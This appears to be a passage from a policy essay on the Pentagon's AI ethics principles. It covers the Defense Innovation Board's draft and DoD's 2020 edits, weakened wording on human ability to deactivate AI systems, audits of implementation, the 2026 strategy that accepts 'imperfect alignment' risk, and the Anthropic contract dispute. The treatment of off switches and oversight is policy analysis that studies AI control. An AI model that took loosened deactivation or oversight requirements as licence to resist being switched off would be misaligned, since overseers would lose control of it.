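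Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint AI Center, defended the broad wording because, PBS reports, he thought specific restrictions could become outdated and handcuff soldiers. His concern was reasonable, since a rule written in 2020 about one kind of neural network might be useless a few years later. But DoD can update specific rules, as it does with other technical standards, and some limits would not become outdated quickly. For example, a requirement that somebody outside the programme approve each new domain of use would work with almost any technology.

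The board wanted wording that would reassure engineers and also leave commanders free, but "appropriate" cannot fully do both. Engineers cannot tell from the word what DoD has promised not to do, so outsiders have to judge the principles by what DoD does with them. This vagueness doesn't prove that the board was insincere, since fifteen months of consultation and a long technical document are more work than a slogan requires.

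Critics also had reason to suspect commercial motives. Simonite (2019) noted in *A Tech Group Suggests Limits for the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that the board included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook and that its report praised the power of military AI. Companies that sell AI or cloud computing could gain from recommendations that DoD adopt more AI and work more closely with industry. They could also gain from principles that calmed their own staff without ruling out many contracts.

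This motive is hard to find in the wording, however. The board gave a military reason for loosening the off-switch requirement, and Hillis, who wanted the strictest version, had co-founded a technology company. The conflict of interest is still a good reason for an independent review, which would have let DoD check the advice without guessing at the members' motives.

### Norms and rivals

The Defense Innovation Board's most ambitious argument was that the United States should act first in setting norms for military AI, because early decisions might determine whether those norms reflected democratic or authoritarian values. Few such norms existed yet. China had said publicly that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Russia was testing AI in live combat. McQuade saw "an opportunity to lead a global dialogue", Nextgov reported, and Murray told VentureBeat that the board wanted a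 leadership role in the ethical use of military AI.

Some commentators agreed. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019) said that the board had gone further than the big technology companies and that DoD could become a leader in setting standards if it adopted and followed the guidelines. DoD's AI office, CDAO, was still making the case in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), which lists "soft power" and the ability to establish global norms among the benefits.

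One of the board's reasons was that international law develops partly from what states do. But customary law forms only when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. If DoD presents its principles as a policy choice, its conduct alone does not create a legal duty for China. The wording is also loose enough that any government could announce that its officers exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and carry on as before.

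Other participants worried that the United States would restrain itself while its rivals did not. Mira Lane, head of ethics and society at Microsoft, told the board at Stanford that "the threat gets a vote". Americans might debate the ethics of autonomous weapons while potential enemies built them, she said, and the United States would then have to respond. Marcuse, who also worried about delay, accused decision-makers in Washington of "shipping risk from the cubicle to the foxhole" by holding back technology to protect themselves from awkward questions, so that soldiers went into battle without it.

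Serious objections to slow adoption are not necessarily objections to ethical principles. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in *Michele Flournoy statement* that DoD had to "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of "responsible AI" because China was working hard to overtake it. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* (2022) blamed slow adoption on the Pentagon's bureaucracy, antiquated purchasing system and risk-averse culture. Niewood, however, counted ethical concerns among several reasons DoD had struggled to field AI.

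Principles might reduce that delay by settling arguments that would otherwise recur in every programme. They might also add to it if a cautious official who isn't sure what "appropriate" means orders another review. The vague wording that preserves commanders' freedom could therefore slow the supply of their equipment.

The board also made an argument that does not depend on what rivals do. It wrote that any advantage gained at the expense of America's democratic values would be "self-defeating", because DoD exists to defend a country that holds them. This moral argument is reasonable, but in making it the board concedes that behaving badly might give DoD a military advantage, which DoD should turn down. The board also wrote that DoD has a duty to preserve its technological advantage, but did not explain what to do when that duty conflicts with democratic values.

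### Where is Schmidt's line?

Schmidt came closest to naming something DoD must never do when he spoke of a line it should not cross. Federal News Network reported that he explained "a human in the loop" as "human control, human responsibility". That explanation has to be reconciled with the board's concession that people cannot always be in the loop, given the scale of interactions, time and cost.

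If "in the loop" means that a person approves every action, the two statements contradict each other. They are easier to reconcile if Schmidt meant that people must keep authority over a system and answer for what it does. The board made a similar point right after its concession, writing that people still have a supervisory capacity and are "the responsible agents for AI systems". On this reading, a cyber-defence program could block thousands of intrusions a minute while an officer supervised it and remained responsible for the outcome.

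The board could have drawn a firmer line at the use of force. In the supporting document it wrote that, for moral and legal purposes, "the use of force requires human deliberation", but it did not specify when the deliberation has to happen. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander may deliberate before activating a weapon that then selects its own targets. Schmidt's line might allow that weapon and rule out only one that nobody supervises, or it might rule out both, and the principles do not settle which. Shanahan had said that he might have only "seconds and microseconds" in a future war, so the answer would make a real difference to what DoD could build.

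### What a useful principle costs

All of the board's arguments face the same problem. Any principle that changes what DoD does must sometimes slow it down or rule out an option it would have used. A principle can avoid this only by repeating what DoD already does, in which case it changes nothing.

The board could answer that giving up an option does not always make an army weaker. Suppose the launcher-spotting software will be useful for five years, and proper testing would delay it by six months, a tenth of that time. Suppose also that the software may have a hidden fault that would make it worthless, and that testing would find the fault and let the contractor fix it within the six months. Testing is then worth the delay if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. If the fault could also kill civilians or friendly troops, testing is worth the delay at a lower chance. DoD would usually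 be better off without the option of fielding untested software.

Waiting for testing is harder to justify in an emergency. If a war starts tomorrow and ends within six months, the tested software will arrive too late to help. A commander might reasonably prefer software that probably works to none, but the fourth principle, read strictly, would forbid using it. The board did say that one principle may override another, which might permit an exception.

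Better engineering cannot stop the principles from hampering warfighting when a system works as designed and the objection is to what it does. For example, the launcher software has to trade missed launchers against false alarms. If the principles rule out a setting that the Law of War permits, some launchers survive and fire. If they allow it, they give local farmers no more protection than the law already does.

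## What did the Pentagon adopt in February 2020, and what has become of it?

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the five principles on 24 February 2020, almost four months after the board voted for them. DoD kept the board's headings but edited every principle, making some passages stricter and others looser. DoD does not appear to have withdrawn the principles since, but in January 2026 it changed what it means by "responsible AI" and told officials to bring older guidance into line.

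### The announcement

Esper presented the principles as part of a push to adopt AI faster. In the Department of Defense's official release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI" to keep their strategic position and win future wars, and that nothing would change America's commitment to "responsible and lawful behavior". The department also wrote that AI raises "new ethical ambiguities and risks", so it evidently expected the principles to do more than repeat the Law of War.

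Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, and Lieutenant General Shanahan of the Joint AI Center briefed reporters the same day. *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (Lopez, 2020) reports that Deasy called the principles a foundation for the ethical design and use of AI. Shanahan said DoD owed it to the public and the troops to adopt principles that reflect a free and open society. He also gave a competitive reason, saying that the first nation to master AI would win future wars and that the nation that "successfully implements AI principles" would lead in AI for many years. The claim that principles would bring leadership was close to the board's own view, but in 2020 there was no track record to test it against.

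Schmidt said in the release that Esper's decision showed countries around the world that DoD was committed to ethics. On 5 March, at the Defense Innovation Board's next public meeting, he called the principles "the index all the other countries are now gonna judge". The transcript is garbled, but he probably meant that people would judge other countries against them. He did not mention in those remarks that DoD had changed the board's wording.

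### How the adopted text differs

DoD did not explain its edits in the release, and Lopez's report of the announcement gives no reasons for them either. These are the main ones:

| Principle | The board's text | The adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| All five | "should" | "will" |
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise appropriate judgement | "DoD personnel" exercise appropriate judgement "and care" |
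| Responsible | People answer for development, deployment, use and "outcomes" | Personnel answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | A well-defined "domain of use" | "Well-defined uses" |
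| Reliable | Safety, security and "robustness" | Safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Avoid "unintended harm or disruption" | Avoid "unintended consequences" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" disengagement or deactivation | The ability to "disengage or deactivate", with no mention of who or what does it |
| Governable | "Unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "Unintended behavior" |

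The board wrote "should" because it could only advise. The version Esper adopted says "will", which commits the department to following the advice, but the commitment is still vague because it uses the word "appropriate".

The word "care" adds a little to the first principle. A commander who glances at the drone software's error rate and orders a strike has used judgement, but arguably not care. Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" makes it clearer whom the principle binds, but leaves out the contractor who built the software.

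Dropping "outcomes" could matter more. If the software flags a farmer's lorry and a strike kills the driver, people are responsible for the death under the board's text, whereas under the adopted text they are responsible for developing, deploying and using the software. Each could then argue that they did their own part properly. The Law of War still applies to the commander, so the change probably has more effect on non-combat systems, such as a program that wrongly blocks someone's promotion.

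"Minimize" is weaker than "avoid" but more realistic, since engineers can rarely remove all bias from a machine-learning system. Either way, the principle requires only "deliberate steps." DoD also dropped the words that limited the principle to bias that harms people, so the adopted text covers more kinds of bias.

The third principle became broader because "relevant personnel" could include people who are not technical experts, such as the operator who checks the software's flags and the commander who acts on them.

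The edits to the fourth principle, which replaced "domain of use" with "uses" and "robustness" with "effectiveness", seem to be a step backwards. The drone software's domain of use would include conditions such as daylight and open desert, but its "use" might be just finding launchers. Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes with it. A system can be effective on an ordinary day and still fail if someone repaints a lorry. DoD may have meant its wording to include all this, but testers can no longer cite words that explicitly require it.

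### The off switch again

DoD's edits to the fifth principle largely undid the amendment that Danny Hillis had won in October, when he insisted that people must be able to turn AI systems off. The draft he objected to called for systems with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems", and DoD adopted the same words. The most natural reading of both versions is that the AI systems themselves have this ability. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) nevertheless interprets the adopted principle as requiring that "human operators" have it. The adopted text does not mention operators, and the word "human" does not appear in any of the five principles.

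In practice the deletion permits few new designs, because the board's "or" had already made a human-operated off switch optional. But the board's wording at least showed engineers that such a switch was an option, and arms-control advocates could have quoted that wording.

Removing "escalatory" also changed the emphasis more than the scope, because "or other behavior" had already covered everything else. But the word was the principles' only reference to escalation. "Unintended consequences" is broader than "unintended harm or disruption", and read literally, it covers more than any system could avoid.

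### From principles to tasks

Klare reports that Shanahan told reporters devising the principles "was the easy part" and the "real hard part" was "understanding where those ethics principles need to be applied". DoD had just asked Congress for $800 million for the Joint AI Center and Project Maven. Klare thought the department was buying AI weapons at top speed while the ethical work had barely begun.

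Analysts had expected this difficulty before DoD adopted the principles. In a November 2019 article in The National Interest, also published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they warned that the real challenge was only beginning. They called for strong leadership from the Joint AI Center, support from senior officers and more technical experts inside DoD.

In an earlier study of military software, the board had urged DoD to maximise speed. In *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, Morgan Dwyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked how DoD could keep AI traceable without burdening fast-moving programmes with documents, and who would decide when speed and traceability conflicted. She also asked whether the principles would be strict requirements or flexible features. The adopted text does not settle any of these questions.

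DoD gave the Joint AI Center the job of coordinating the work. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles and issued six "tenets" for putting them into practice, on matters such as oversight, testing and training. In 2022 DoD closed the centre and gave its duties to a new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

The same year, DoD published a *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* with 64 "lines of effort". Each is a task for a particular office, such as producing a testing tool or appointing someone to lead the work. This was an advance on the five sentences of the 2020 principles, because an auditor can check whether an office has finished a task. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, the plan also included the theory that responsible AI should make DoD adopt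 the technology faster, because people hesitate to use AI they do not trust.

The principles received their strongest policy backing in January 2023, when DoD revised Directive 3000.09 to require that the use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the principles and the 2022 plan. A directive is standing policy, so it carries more weight than a memo, but this one covers only weapons.

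The DoD Office of Inspector General found that by late 2024 CDAO, the office in charge, was overdue with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. The delay left CDAO's responsibilities unclear and caused confusion between it and the chief information officer.

### What the auditors found in 2026

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, about four years after DoD issued the plan. Only three of the ten authorised positions on the responsible AI staff, which were supposed to include an AI ethicist, were filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies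 during a reorganisation.

The council through which the services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Officials in four parts of DoD said they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council has met again since, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

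GAO also surveyed ten parts of DoD between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI project. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. All ten had taken at least one step towards the tenet on governance. But four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the fourth principle calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life.

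Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations. Finding risks is the purpose of a careful review, so the four offices that found none may deserve more scrutiny. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. This is a direct obstacle to the third principle, which requires auditable data sources.

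Ten projects are too few to represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that some of the projects were at an early stage. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she explained that the tenets have weak status because they come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction".

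GAO recommended that DoD give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. DoD agreed by email to do both, but a GAO representative told NPR that DoD had done neither by 22 October.

### Did the principles slow the Pentagon down?

Nobody appears to have compared how long similar military AI projects take with and without ethical review, so the evidence is indirect. The 378 reported uses show that the principles did not stop DoD from adopting a lot of AI, though it might have adopted more without them.

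Auditors have mostly traced DoD's difficulties to other causes. GAO found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although many of its offices were already doing so, Inside Defense reported. In another audit, GAO asked DoD to define its AI workforce, and the department had not finished by September 2025. The inspector general thought the late policies might keep DoD from getting AI's full benefits, in which case too little governance would be a cause of delay.

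The 2026 survey suggests the same thing. Officials said that better access to people who understood the guidelines would help them use AI responsibly. The tenets can hardly be delaying a project that has no requirements matching them.

The evidence suggests that the half-implemented principles did little to slow DoD, but it doesn't show that strict ones would be harmless. If DoD had completed all 64 tasks and enforced them, projects might have waited longer for approval. Pete Hegseth, who became secretary in 2025, complained in a January 2026 speech about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He was speaking of the department's committees in general, so we can't tell from his complaint how much of the delay came from ethics.

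### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out his own approach on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). DoD has also used the name "Department of War" since 2025. The memorandum neither repealed nor mentioned the five principles, but it gave "responsible AI" a different meaning, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

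Hegseth ordered DoD not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to use models free from supplier policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In theory the department can meet both these demands and the 2020 principles, because the demands concern what suppliers may do to their models and the principles govern DoD's own conduct. It could require a supplier to permit every lawful use and still refuse, under the fourth principle, to use a model for a task on which nobody has tested it.

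Other parts of the memorandum are harder to reconcile with the principles. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The board had warned that retraining a system creates a new model, which needs new tests. Thirty days may be enough to test a program that drafts emails, but it is very little time to test a model that helps plan strikes. Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where DoD must eliminate "blockers". He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that an AI does not behave quite as its makers intend.

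He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The five principles come from a secretary's memo, so the board can apparently waive them. CDAO must also make all existing AI policy agree with the new strategy, so if the two conflict, the older text is likely to be changed.

Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to eliminate. That description goes somewhat further than the memorandum, which redefines responsible AI in a separate section. In its October audit, GAO still described responsible AI as DoD's way of implementing the 2020 principles, and listed the January demands as a clarification. The new Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's memorandum and DoD's 2023 adoption strategy as its authority, so the older documents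 have not entirely lapsed.

Congress could give some of this work more protection by putting it into law, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements set by statute. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, both armed services committees included AI governance frameworks in their versions of the defence authorization act for 2026.

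### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude model DoD was already using. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, six years to the day after Esper adopted the principles, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept all lawful uses within three days. The company refused, and in March Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk and excluded Claude from DoD's systems.

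Amodei, who had attended one of the board's roundtables in 2019, based part of his refusal on reliability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence but said that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The fourth principle also concerns reliability. DoD is not publicly known to use these systems in autonomous weapons, and it could answer that its testing rules and Directive 3000.09 already stop it from fielding an unreliable weapon. But it can waive or rewrite those policies, and a contract would have bound it even if it did.

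The department had a practical objection to letting a supplier control the limits. Emil Michael, an under secretary, doubted that Anthropic could be trusted not to disable its software during an operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch".

The courts have split over the exclusion. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals judges ruled on procurement law, fair procedure and free speech, and did not decide whether DoD was following its ethical principles.

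While that ruling stands, a supplier that insists on its own limits risks exclusion. The remaining limits on how DoD uses a commercial model are the law and the department's own policies, including the five principles, which DoD interprets itself.
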